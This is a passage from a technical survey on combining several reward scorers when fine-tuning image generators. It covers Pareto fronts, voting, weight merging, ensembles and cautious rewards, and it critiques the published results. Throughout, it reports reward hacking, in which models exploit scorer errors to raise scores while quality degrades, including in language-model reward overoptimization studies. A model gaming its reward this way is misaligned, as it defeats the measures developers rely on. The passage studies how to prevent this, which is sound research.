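In the first 200 steps, the images came to match the prompt better with almost no loss in HP. In the last 100, CLIPScore gained less than one percentage point while HP lost more than three. A generator can often improve on all the scores at first, but trade-offs appear as further gains become harder.

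The percentages understate the damage. HP's loss comes to about 0.034 points, more than 25 times its usual standard deviation among images for one prompt. CLIPScore's gain, about 0.021 points, is less than one of its own. (Those standard deviations come from a different run, so the comparison is rough.)

A common way to handle conflicting scores is to compare images without deciding how much a gain on one scorer makes up for a loss on another. One image *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto front. In the four-image example, C dominates D, and no image dominates A, B or C. The front therefore contains the winner under each of the three rules and excludes only D.

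*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024; not the Lee who led the CaPO work) applies Pareto selection to reinforcement learning. It scores each batch for beauty, human preference, match to the prompt and positive emotion, then updates the generator using only the images on the Pareto front. It also adds a label to the prompt naming one of the four scorers, and trains the generator to raise that score when the label is present. At generation time, users can shift the balance without retraining by including all the labels or only some. *POCA*, a method for generating legible text in images, also selects a Pareto-optimal set, on the grounds that weighted sums often make training unstable.

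Selecting the Pareto front can keep unbalanced images. Image A stays on the front despite having the worst HPSv2 score of the four, because it has the best PickScore. Selection also removes fewer images as scorers are added. If the scores are independent, an average of 4.5 images in a batch of 50 are on the front with two scorers, and about 19 with four. Correlated scores make the front smaller, but a developer who adds scorers to cover more aims wants ones that are not strongly correlated.

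CaPO builds training pairs by drawing winners from the Pareto front and losers from the lower front, which consists of the images that dominate no other. It removes duplicates, since an image such as A lies on both fronts. It then trains the generator to match the difference between the two images' average calibrated scores. Averaging again lets a gain in one score offset an equal loss in another, but only after the fronts have determined which pairs to use.

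Lee and colleagues compared selecting images by Pareto fronts with selecting those that had the highest and lowest sums of calibrated scores. They tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) using MPS to score preference, VQAScore to score match to the prompt, and VILA to score beauty. Measured by VILA, the tuned model's win rate over the untuned model was 79.2% with fronts and 75.0% with sums. Measured by MPS, it was 61.2% with both methods. The gain was modest, and they used the same scorers for training and evaluation.

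Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) settle conflicts between scorers by majority vote in *BalancedDPO*. For each pair of images, each of four scorers votes for the image it scores higher, and the image with more votes becomes the preferred one for DPO training. The scorers' different scales don't affect the result, because only the sign of each score difference matters. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with this rule and three others. The table shows the share of prompts on which each tuned model beat the original.

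| Rule for picking the winner | HPS | CLIPScore | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Standardized sum | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| One scorer at random | 83.8% | 56.2% | 49.2% | 38.0% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Standardizing alone improved all four results, which is direct evidence that scale matters in image tuning. The vote's further lead is harder to interpret because Tamboli and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the current model every 100 steps, which lets the generator drift further from its starting point. When they kept the vote but left the reference fixed, the win rates fell to 63.0% for HPS and 47.1% for PickScore, both lower than for ordinary DPO trained on human choices. The high scores therefore depend on updating the reference model as well as on the vote.

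The evaluation can also make a model look more balanced than it is. For each prompt, the group generated five images and kept the highest value of each score separately. A model could therefore win on CLIPScore with one image and on beauty with another, without making any image that scores well on both.

Voting discards information that a developer may want. A 3–1 majority has the same effect on training as a unanimous vote. Four scorers can also tie 2–2, and under the published rule, the second image then wins. Tamboli and colleagues defend voting on the grounds that giving each scorer its own training loss slows training, because opposite preferences cancel and the update nearly vanishes. But when the scorers split evenly, there may be no good reason to move the generator in either direction.

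### Does a shared target cause reward hacking?

Ba and colleagues propose a deeper cause of hacking than badly chosen weights. They write the usual training loss as

L(x) = C − Σₖ wₖRₖ(x),

where Rₖ(x) is scorer k's score for image x and C is a constant that serves as an upper bound for all prompts. But the best achievable score depends on the prompt, as they show with ICT scores for 50 images on each of 20 prompts. If C lies above the highest total that an acceptable image can reach for some prompt, they argue, training pushes the total past that limit, and quality collapses. They present this as a proof that a single global target induces hacking.

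The argument does not establish that, because C is a constant and drops out of the gradient of the loss. The generator receives the same updates whether C is zero, a million, or a different number for every prompt.

Another step fails when there are several scorers. The proposition states that if an image's total score is higher than that of any acceptable image, at least one of its individual scores must also be higher than any acceptable image's. Suppose the acceptable images for a prompt have scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their highest total is 1, and the highest value of each score is also 1. An image with scores of (0.8, 0.8) has a total of 1.6, but neither of its scores exceeds 1.

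The argument gives no derivation for its crucial step, that quality falls when the total passes the limit. This step would follow if "acceptable" meant "above a certain quality", since an image that outscores every acceptable one must then be unacceptable. But that would be equally true with a single prompt, so it doesn't depend on differences between prompts. The argument actually depends on some bad images outscoring all the good ones, and on training being able to find them. This is the usual explanation of reward hacking, and it applies to any target that training never reaches.

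A target for each prompt can still be useful if it sets the point where training stops. With a loss of (target − score)², for instance, the gradient shrinks as the score approaches the target and is zero when the score reaches it. PG-OT (Pareto-guided optimal transport), developed by Ba and colleagues, has a stopping point of this kind.

Before training, PG-OT generates 50 images for each prompt, scores them with CLIPScore, ICT, HPS and HP, and stores the scores of those on the Pareto front. During training, it takes new images whose scores the front dominates and computes how to move them onto the front at the lowest total cost. Optimal transport is the mathematics of this kind of problem. If γ(i, m) is the share of image i assigned to front point m, the method chooses γ to minimize

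Σ γ(i, m) · ‖Rᵢ − Rₘ‖²,

where Rᵢ and Rₘ are the two lists of scores, plus a term that spreads the assignments out and makes them quick to compute. The gradient of the cost then passes back through the scorers to the generator. Each image moves toward front points near its own mix of scores, so a beautiful but inaccurate image need not have the same goal as an accurate but plain one. The published formula does not rescale the scores, so the choice of units still affects which front points count as near.

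The other main part removes scorers. Ba and colleagues had measured how often each scorer predicted human choices: 60% for CLIPScore, 73% for HPS, and 88% for both ICT and HP. They call ICT and HP "strong", though both come from their own earlier work, as does one of the two test sets. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o, a vision-language model, inspects sample images for the typical damage each scorer causes, such as over-saturation and vertical stripes for HPS. If it finds any, training drops that scorer and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the reported run, training dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIPScore at step 600. From step 800, PG-OT stopped using the stored fronts and moved each image toward better ones from the current batch, as judged by ICT and HP.

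The group's own measurements cast some doubt on how well this identifies which reward is causing the hacking. On one prompt, human experts judged that HPS-induced hacking began at step 200. But the average HPS score on that prompt fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, while ICT and HP rose. The experts evidently recognized the look of images tuned to HPS even though the HPS score was not rising.

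Ba and colleagues introduced two measures to evaluate the results. The *joint domination rate* is the share of the tuned model's images that dominate the untuned model's image for the same prompt. The *joint collapse rate* is the share dominated by the untuned model's image. An average can rise because one score increases sharply while the others fall, but that does not raise the domination rate. If four scores were independent and tuning changed nothing, both rates would be about 6%.

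| Method | Domination, ICT and HP | Domination, all four | Collapse, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum (ICT 2, HP 3, CLIPScore 2, HPS 3) | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Squared distance to each scorer's limit for the prompt | 28.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

PG-OT leads on all three measures, but its largest lead, nearly 12 points, is doubtful. The model tuned to HP alone beat the original on ICT for 52.5% of images and on HP for 90.3%, so it must have beaten the original on both for at least 42.7%, not the reported 36.2%. Unless the paper computed these figures on different images, PG-OT's lead on that measure is at most about 5 points. Its 3.4-point lead on all four scores doesn't have this problem. With ReFL instead of DRaFT as the training method, PG-OT reached 13.5% on the four-score measure and the weighted sum reached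 9.2%.

The method in the third row tests the theory most directly. It sets separate limits for each prompt and uses a loss that stops at those limits, but it did worse than the weighted sum on all four scores and collapsed more often.

Removing scorers seems to matter more than the fronts. Only 7.4% of images dominated the original on all four scores when the method used stored fronts and transport but kept all four scorers, a smaller share than with the weighted sum. Letting GPT-4o remove scorers raised this to 14.9%, and the final stage with ICT and HP added 2.2 points. *Strong Reward Only*, an abstract on a similar method, concludes that tuning to several scorers does not inherently prevent reward hacking and that the outcome depends on how reliable the scorers are.

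Human judgments support the same conclusion. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred PG-OT to the untuned model 76% of the time, to the weighted sum 80%, and to the model tuned to HP alone only 61%. The strongest rival was therefore the model tuned to a single scorer, while the weighted sum of four scorers did no better against PG-OT than the untuned model.

### Merging separately tuned models

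Developers can also keep the scorers apart during training and combine the resulting models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start several copies of one pretrained model, tune each copy to a different scorer, and average the weights. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θₖ for those of the copy tuned to scorer k, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σₖ λₖ(θₖ − θ₀),

where the shares λₖ add up to one. Scale causes no trouble here, because the method never adds the scores. A user can also choose the shares after training and change them at no cost, whereas every new weighting of a combined reward requires another training run.

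Neural networks are not linear, so averaging their weights could easily produce a broken model. The method assumes that, on each scorer, the merged model scores at least as high as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. Rame and colleagues prove that this approximately holds in a simplified setting and treat it elsewhere as a hypothesis to test. The assumption is plausible when all copies start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them, but it becomes less safe as tuning gets longer and more aggressive.

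In one image experiment, researchers used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic scorers. One scorer, ava, was trained on photographs, and the other, cafe, on a mix of real-life and manga images. The researchers generated 10,000 images. For each scorer, they discarded the lower-scoring half and tuned a copy of the model on the rest. Merging the two copies gave better trade-offs between the two scores than tuning models on a mixture of the scores. When the cafe copy made up 10% or 20% of the merge, the merged model beat the ava copy even on ava's own score.

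This test was unlikely to produce reward hacking or sharp conflict between the scorers, because keeping the better half of a fixed set of images optimizes only weakly for either score, and both scorers measure beauty. The evaluation also did not include a held-out scorer.

In the CaPO paper, Lee and colleagues object to merging because tuning to a single scorer is prone to over-optimization, so the models are already damaged when they are combined. Their results only partly support this objection. On SDXL, CaPO's selection by fronts did better than merging. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, merging models tuned separately with CaPO gave a slightly higher MPS win rate, 59.4% against 59.0%, and the paper calls the two methods comparable under two other training losses.

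Ba and colleagues also measured PickScore, which they did not use in training. Training on any of their four weighted sums lowered it, from 22.74 for the untuned model to between 22.68 and 22.70, while their merged models scored 22.74 to 22.76. The merged models did slightly worse than the sums on domination across all four training scores, at about 11% against 12% to 13%.

One possible reason is that the separate models were damaged in different ways, so averaging diluted each kind of damage. A simpler possibility is that merging helped by shrinking each model's weight changes, which an equal merge of four models reduces to a quarter of their size. Clark and colleagues had already found that scaling down the changes of a single tuned model preserves its score on a held-out scorer. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the merged model with a single-scorer model whose changes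 had been scaled down to match.

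## Does averaging scorers reduce exploitation in practice?

A direct test would tune the same generator once against each scorer and once against all of them together, then have people or a held-out scorer judge the pictures. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of this kind in *Follow-Your-Preference*, using inpainting (filling in a masked part of an existing picture) as the task.

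### Nine scorers and their average rank

The group tuned two inpainting models, BrushNet (a diffusion model) and FLUX.1 Fill (a flow model). For each prompt and masked picture, they generated 16 candidates from different seeds. A scorer ranked the candidates, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became the winner and loser of a DPO pair.

The experiment used nine scorers: CLIPScore, the LAION aesthetic model, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward, UnifiedReward, VQAScore and Perception Encoder. VQAScore uses a vision-language model to judge whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and Perception Encoder is a newer model trained to match images with text. The ensemble run used the average rank across all nine scorers to choose the winner and loser in each pair, while a control run used random pairs. All the runs had the same training settings.

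The nine scorers then rated every tuned model on two benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench. Shen and colleagues set aside three scorers that were unreliable as evaluators, which left 12 ratings for each generator, from six scorers on two benchmarks. The model tuned with the ensemble came first or second in 11 of the 12 on BrushNet and in 7 of the 12 on FLUX.1 Fill. However, all six scorers belong to the ensemble, and a generator trained on the average choice of nine scorers should get high ratings from most of them, whether or not its pictures are better.

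GPT-4 was not part of the ensemble, so its ratings are a more independent check. It gave each result up to 40 points for beauty, 30 for structure and 30 for match to the prompt. On 500 pairs of results, it agreed with volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore.

| Source of the training pairs | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench | Average |
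|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Random pairs | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | **84.7** | **68.2** | 72.6 |
| PickScore | **82.7** | **59.6** | 84.2 | 67.1 | **73.4** |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 | 73.3 |

A single scorer beat the ensemble in all four tests. PickScore did best on BrushNet, and HPSv2 did best on FLUX.1 Fill. The margins were only 0.1 to 0.6 points, and training on random pairs moved the ratings by as much as 0.4, so some of these differences may be noise. But the results don't show that the ensemble did better than a well-chosen scorer, and PickScore alone matched the ensemble's average.

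The ensemble of nine scorers was never more than 0.6 points behind the best single scorer, whereas PickScore was up to 1.1 points behind and HPSv2 up to 2.8. A developer who doesn't know which scorer suits a generator therefore loses little by averaging all nine.

### Opposite tastes

Shen and colleagues attribute the difference between the generators to the scorers' biases, which they identified by looking at sample pictures. HPSv2 gives higher scores to pictures with bright light, complex and detailed compositions, and vivid colors, while PickScore gives higher scores to those with dim light, simple compositions, and muted colors. BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, so training with HPSv2 made them glaring and overworked. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, which the same training improved.

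The scores support part of this account. On BrushNet, training on PickScore's choices lowered the HPSv2 rating on both benchmarks. On FLUX.1 Fill there was no such conflict, and training on HPSv2's choices raised the PickScore rating slightly more than training on PickScore's own choices did. Whether two scorers conflict thus depends on what the generator's images are like before tuning. Two scorers that favor different levels of vividness may still both give a dull picture a higher score when it gains color.

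Averaging reduces error most when scorers have opposite preferences, because their errors are then negatively correlated. The variance of the average error of K scorers is s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K), where s² is the variance of each scorer's error and ρ is the correlation between errors. With two scorers and ρ = −0.5, the variance falls to s²/4, the same as with four independent scorers. At ρ = −1, the two scorers' errors cancel completely. This applies only to traits on which the scorers' preferences are opposed, such as brightness.

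### Scaling up the preference data

The group then increased the number of candidates per prompt and, separately, the amount of training data, using HPSv2, PickScore or the ensemble to choose the training pairs. With HPSv2, scaling raised the ratings from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic model, but GPT-4's ratings fell sharply in the later stages. This is reward hacking if GPT-4 is the better judge. It also suggests that the scorers share an error, because the three that weren't used to choose the training pairs also gave higher ratings to the pictures that GPT-4 marked down.

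The ensemble scaled more steadily and gave the best results overall. The final ensemble-tuned version of FLUX.1 Fill reached GPT-4 ratings of 87.6 on BrushBench and 72.3 on EditBench, compared with 83.9 and 67.0 for the untuned model.

Differences in learning rate weaken this comparison. The group searched for good training settings before scaling up, and the rates it chose varied widely. On BrushNet, the rate for HPSv2 was 10 times the ensemble's and 100 times PickScore's, so HPSv2's decline may partly reflect its higher rate. On FLUX.1 Fill, the ensemble had the highest rate, 10 times HPSv2's and 100 times PickScore's, which may have contributed to its lead. In blind comparisons, thirty volunteers preferred the ensemble-tuned models to earlier inpainting models, but they saw no pictures from models tuned to a single scorer.

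The optimization was mild. All the training pairs came from the original generator, so the scorers never scored the stranger pictures that a heavily tuned model can produce. Inpainting also leaves part of each picture fixed.

### Optimizing the starting noise

ReNO, a 2024 method by Eyring and colleagues, leaves the generator's weights unchanged and improves the starting noise for one picture at a time. The generator must turn noise into a picture in a single step. ReNO scores the picture, computes how to change the noise to raise the score, and adjusts the noise slightly. It repeats this 50 times and keeps the highest-scoring picture. An extra term in the objective keeps the noise close to what the generator saw in training.

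The score is a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore, with weights of 1, 5, 0.05 and 1. These weights offset the different scales but still give ImageReward the most influence. Eyring and colleagues tested every combination of the four on SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, and the table shows some of the results. The attribute binding figures average three scores, which measure whether the colors, shapes and textures in the prompt end up on the right objects. The beauty rating comes from the LAION aesthetic model, which was not part of the objective.

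| Scorers in the sum | Attribute binding | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.625 | 5.475 |
| PickScore | 0.588 | 5.711 |
| HPSv2 | 0.625 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.705 | 5.611 |
| PickScore and HPSv2 | 0.631 | **5.776** |
| ImageReward and HPSv2 | 0.715 | 5.692 |
| ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore | **0.718** | 5.713 |
| All four | **0.718** | 5.704 |

Using ImageReward alone achieved more than 90% of the full gain in attribute binding, but it made the pictures slightly less beautiful than they were without optimization. Adding HPSv2 eliminated that decline. PickScore helped a little more, and CLIPScore added nothing to the other three combined. Most of the benefit therefore came from pairing a scorer that improved the match to the prompt with one that improved beauty. ImageReward's lead may be overstated, because the benchmark measures attribute binding with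 a BLIP model, and ImageReward is also built on BLIP.

In another test, the group left each scorer out of the sum in turn and used it to evaluate the results. On SD-Turbo, the held-out score rose for 80% (CLIPScore) to 95% (HPSv2) of images. The HPSv2 figure is the least surprising, since PickScore, which has the same backbone, remained in the sum. Over such a short optimization, changes that raise some scores mostly raise the others too. Eyring and colleagues deliberately limit the number of steps, because the noise with the highest possible score would probably exploit the scorers. People preferred ReNO's pictures to those of ordinary SD-Turbo 77% of the time, but the study did not include a single-scorer version.

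### Longer runs with reinforcement learning

The training runs by Hong and colleagues put more pressure on the scorers. Their generator, Janus-Pro, is autoregressive rather than a diffusion model, so it builds a picture token by token, predicting each from those before it. They tuned each of the four versions mentioned earlier for about 3,000 steps. Two of them used Grounding DINO as the object detector.

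The evaluation used WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge, such as what people traditionally eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival. GPT-4o graded the pictures, and the overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and beauty at 10%. The table covers the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

| Reward | Overall, 1B | Realism, 1B | Overall, 7B | Realism, 7B |
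|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.517 |
| Prompt-match judge | 0.370 | 0.475 | 0.485 | **0.580** |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | **0.379** | **0.481** | **0.516** | 0.570 |

The results for the larger model favor combining scorers. HPS and Grounding DINO each made the pictures less realistic when used alone, but together they made them more realistic and produced the highest overall score. Models tuned to HPS oversaturate their pictures and get the required objects wrong, while models tuned to Grounding DINO draw simple scenes centered on those objects. The HPS-only run also began to collapse soon after step 1,200, whereas the combined run improved more steadily.

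However, the combination did not stop the exploitation. Its pictures were still oversaturated because training continued to favor gains in HPS, and distorted structures appeared in all four runs. Adding more scorers did not reliably help. T2I-R1, an existing recipe that adds the prompt-match judge and a question-answering model to the same pair, scored 0.392 overall with the smaller model but only matched the pair's 0.516 with the larger one.

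Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, compared training with one scorer to training with two on the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the flow model FLUX.1-dev. They used GRPO and normalized each scorer's rewards before adding them. In the table, PickScore and GenEval were not used in training. GenEval is a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions.

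| Generator and reward | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, untuned | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| FLUX, HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| FLUX, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |
| SD 1.4, untuned | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| SD 1.4, HPSv2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| SD 1.4, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |

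Tuning FLUX to HPSv2.1 alone lowered its GenEval score by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and adding CLIPScore turned that loss into a small gain. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had much more room to improve, HPSv2.1 alone raised the score by 10 points and adding CLIPScore made no difference. Xue and colleagues also found that models tuned only to HPSv2.1 tended to make unnatural, "oily" pictures, and that adding CLIPScore helped keep the pictures realistic. PickScore was slightly higher for the HPS-only models, but it shares a backbone with HPSv2.1 and may share its bias toward that look.

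On FLUX, the two-scorer run may have avoided damage simply because it raised the HPSv2.1 score only 57% as much as the single-scorer run did. If so, stopping the single-scorer run early might have worked as well. Testing this would require comparing the two runs at the same HPSv2.1 score, which the paper does not do. Its human evaluation compared only tuned and untuned models.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared runs at equal reward, but only to test the KL penalty. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar scores, so the penalty mainly slowed training. For combined rewards, they report sample pictures. A model tuned to GenEval alone drew the right objects but often left out the background, and adding HPS brought back richer scenes. They conclude that using several rewards makes hacking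 milder and delays it, but that hacking can still take over if training runs long enough, so developers need to stop early.

Combining rewards also slows progress on each one. After 300 iterations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the group's single-reward run reached a GenEval score of 0.976, while a run that also used HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore reached 0.924. *PromptRL* (2026) reports a similar reduction, from 0.97 to 0.93, when a model is tuned jointly to GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore.

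Some developers add other safeguards to a combined reward. *AR-GRPO* (2025), which also deals with autoregressive generators, combines CLIP and HPSv2 scores with a measure of image quality and the judgments of a vision-language model. To limit hacking of the CLIP and HPSv2 scores, it adds a coarse version of each with only three levels. A small increase in the original score doesn't raise the coarse score unless it moves the image to a higher level.

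### When more preference scorers made things worse

The newest comparison uses a much stronger generator, FLUX.2-dev, which has 32 billion parameters. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tuned it with several rewards. For one of them, a language model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, and a vision-language model answered them for each picture. The reward was the share answered yes. Two other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, then compared the tuned generators' pictures with the untuned generator's on 1,000 prompts.

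| Reward | Win rate, judged by Gemini | Win rate, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, plus GenEval or text recognition in some stages | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Checklist | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| PickScore and checklist | **57.7%** | **53.7%** |

The ensemble of preference scorers did worse than PickScore alone and lost most comparisons with the untuned generator. Pairing PickScore with the checklist did better than using either alone. The three main scorers in the ensemble all build on CLIP, so they may share many errors. The checklist measures something PickScore largely misses.

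The comparison is not a clean test of the scorers, though. The ensemble followed an existing recipe for the training method DiffusionNFT, which has five stages and switches to different prompts in two of them. Ban and colleagues ran each setup with only one random seed, and they chose the best checkpoint of each run using the same prompts and the same Gemini judge as in the table. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, adding the checklist raised PickScore's win rate from 33% to 52% according to Gemini, but only from 40% to 45% according to GPT-5.4. (All the Ideogram runs also included a reward for accurate text.)

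Evaluation with public scorers could easily have failed to reveal the ensemble's flaws, because such scorers can be too similar to the training rewards. For example, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) crosses out the held-out scores of a DiffusionNFT model tuned to several rewards because those rewards were so closely related to the held-out scorers.

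Ban and colleagues also had human votes from Arena, the company where most of them work, which ranks models using blind comparisons by users. Their final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 and the untuned model 1133, a gap equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The final version used the preference scorer and the checklist, along with a penalty for unrequested additions, checks for known hacks, and an average of two models' weights. The votes support the combined changes, but they don't show how much combining the scorers contributed, because no single-scorer version was included.

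In the human comparisons by Ba and colleagues, the weighted sum of four scorers also did worse than the strongest scorer alone.

### When averaging helps

The successful combinations paired scorers with different or opposite faults, such as one that favored strong color and one that favored bare scenes. When one scorer rewards more of a trait and another rewards less, their average peaks somewhere in between. The generator gains nothing by going past that peak, so averaging can keep it from exaggerating the trait however long training lasts, as long as the two pressures stay balanced. They did not stay balanced in the combined run by Hong and colleagues, because the detector did not directly penalize saturated color.

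The sum has no such peak for traits that all the scorers favor or overlook. Once a generator has used up the easy improvements, it can still raise its score by changing the traits they all favor, and it can change the ones they all overlook without lowering its score. This probably explains why averaging looks best in short or mild optimization, such as ReNO's 50 steps or DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and why distorted objects survive in longer runs. Averaging is therefore most useful with a limit on training, and finding the best stopping point requires a judge outside the ensemble.

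He and colleagues instead keep a single score as the reward and use the other scorers only to estimate how uncertain that score is.

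## Does penalizing disagreement, or trusting the lowest score, work better?

An average doesn't show how much the scorers disagree. Scores of 2 and 0 have the same average as scores of 1 and 1, but if both scorers measure the same thing, at least one of the first two scores must be wrong. Developers can instead use a reward that falls when scorers disagree, so that a generator gains less by exploiting the errors of only one.

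### Two cautious rewards

The *worst-case reward* for an image x is the lowest of its K scores:

R_min(x) = min over k of rₖ(x).

The *variance-penalized reward* starts from the average score, r̄(x), and subtracts a multiple of the variance between scorers:

R_var(x) = r̄(x) − λ · (1/K) Σₖ (rₖ(x) − r̄(x))².

The weight λ sets the price of disagreement, and at λ = 0 only the average remains. Here are both rewards for three images, with invented scores that are already on the same scale:

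| Image | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Average | Lowest score | Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 | Variance-penalized, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | **1.10** | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | **0.70** | 0.80 | **0.79** |
| C | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | **0.82** | 0.64 |

A has the highest average because of one very high score. B has the highest minimum score, and the scorers nearly agree on it. The variance-penalized reward is highest for C at λ = 0.5 and for B at λ = 1.

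With two scorers, using the lowest score also penalizes disagreement, because the lowest score equals the average minus half the gap between them. The variance penalty instead subtracts λ times the square of half the gap. At λ = 0.5, it subtracts less than the worst-case reward does when the gap is under 4 points, and more when the gap is larger than that.

Because the variance penalty squares the gap between scores, an image's reward can fall when one score rises and the other stays the same. At λ = 1, an image with scores of 0.7 and 0.2 gets a reward of 0.39, more than A gets, although A has the same second score and a much higher first one. Favoring the lower-scoring image makes sense if A's high score is probably a mistake, but not if it reflects a real merit. The worst-case reward gives both images 0.2.

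The case for using the lowest score is that it is less likely to be too high. If each score is the true quality plus an error, the lowest score is too high only when every scorer overrates the image. With five independent scorers, each as likely to overrate as to underrate, that happens for one image in 32.

But ordinary noise affects the lowest score more than the average. If two scorers have independent, normally distributed errors with variance 1, the error variance is 0.5 for their average and 0.68 for their minimum. (The minimum also underrates every image by the same expected amount, but this doesn't affect the ranking.) The lowest score works better when scorers occasionally make very large overestimates, which are also the errors that training exploits.

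Using the lowest score also requires the scorers to share a zero point. Scorers trained on pairwise choices have an arbitrary zero point that can differ from prompt to prompt, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum meaningless. They fixed the zero point in their own reward models by adding a small multiple of (r⁺ + r⁻)² to the training loss, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Developers who use public image scorers can instead standardize each scorer's scores within each prompt. The lowest score then comes from the scorer that rates an image worst relative to the others made for that prompt.

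### What happened with language models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) took both rewards from older work on optimization and reinforcement learning and applied them to tuning language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble usually had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

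In the first test, the ensemble selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. All three combinations (average, lowest score and variance-penalized) improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from having an ensemble. With noisy labels, however, the average was the only one of the three that eventually overoptimized, meaning that its gold score fell as the selection became stricter.

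Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rewards reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered its final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between the five reward models during training with noisy labels. The variance increased about 2.5 times when the reward was the models' average score, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Averaging let the language model move toward answers on which the reward models disagreed, which would be expected if it was exploiting some of them.

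This setup suits disagreement methods. The gold model defined the correct labels, and the flips were random, so the labels contained no systematic bias for all five reward models to learn. Human preference data can contain such biases. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found several hacks that no ensemble prevented.

They also got a different result for the lowest score, which did worse overall than the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. With two scorers, the average minus the standard deviation equals the lowest score, but with five it is usually a little higher. The lowest score may have done worse because it is noisier. The evidence from language models therefore favors some caution about disagreement, but it is divided on whether to trust the lowest score.

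Zhai and colleagues explain why a KL penalty may not be enough. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for an answer usually depends on how much more likely the tuned model is to give it than the reference model is. If both models give a bad answer very rarely, the penalty for it is close to zero, or even negative, however much the reward model overrates it. Zhai and colleagues therefore subtract the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores as a second penalty.

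### Scoring a picture against the wrong prompts

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) applied a variance penalty to image generation. Its method, TextNorm, first measures how well a scorer distinguishes the right prompt from similar wrong ones. For "a photo of two dogs", the wrong prompts might include "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". Simple rules can produce such prompts, and the group used a language model for more complex cases.

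Let t₀ be the real prompt, t₁ to tₘ the contrasting prompts, and r(t, x) the score of image x with prompt t. The normalized score is a softmax:

s(t₀, x) = exp(r(t₀, x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(r(tⱼ, x)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the prompts, including the real one, and τ controls how strongly differences count. The result lies between 0 and 1 and works like a probability that the real prompt is the right one.

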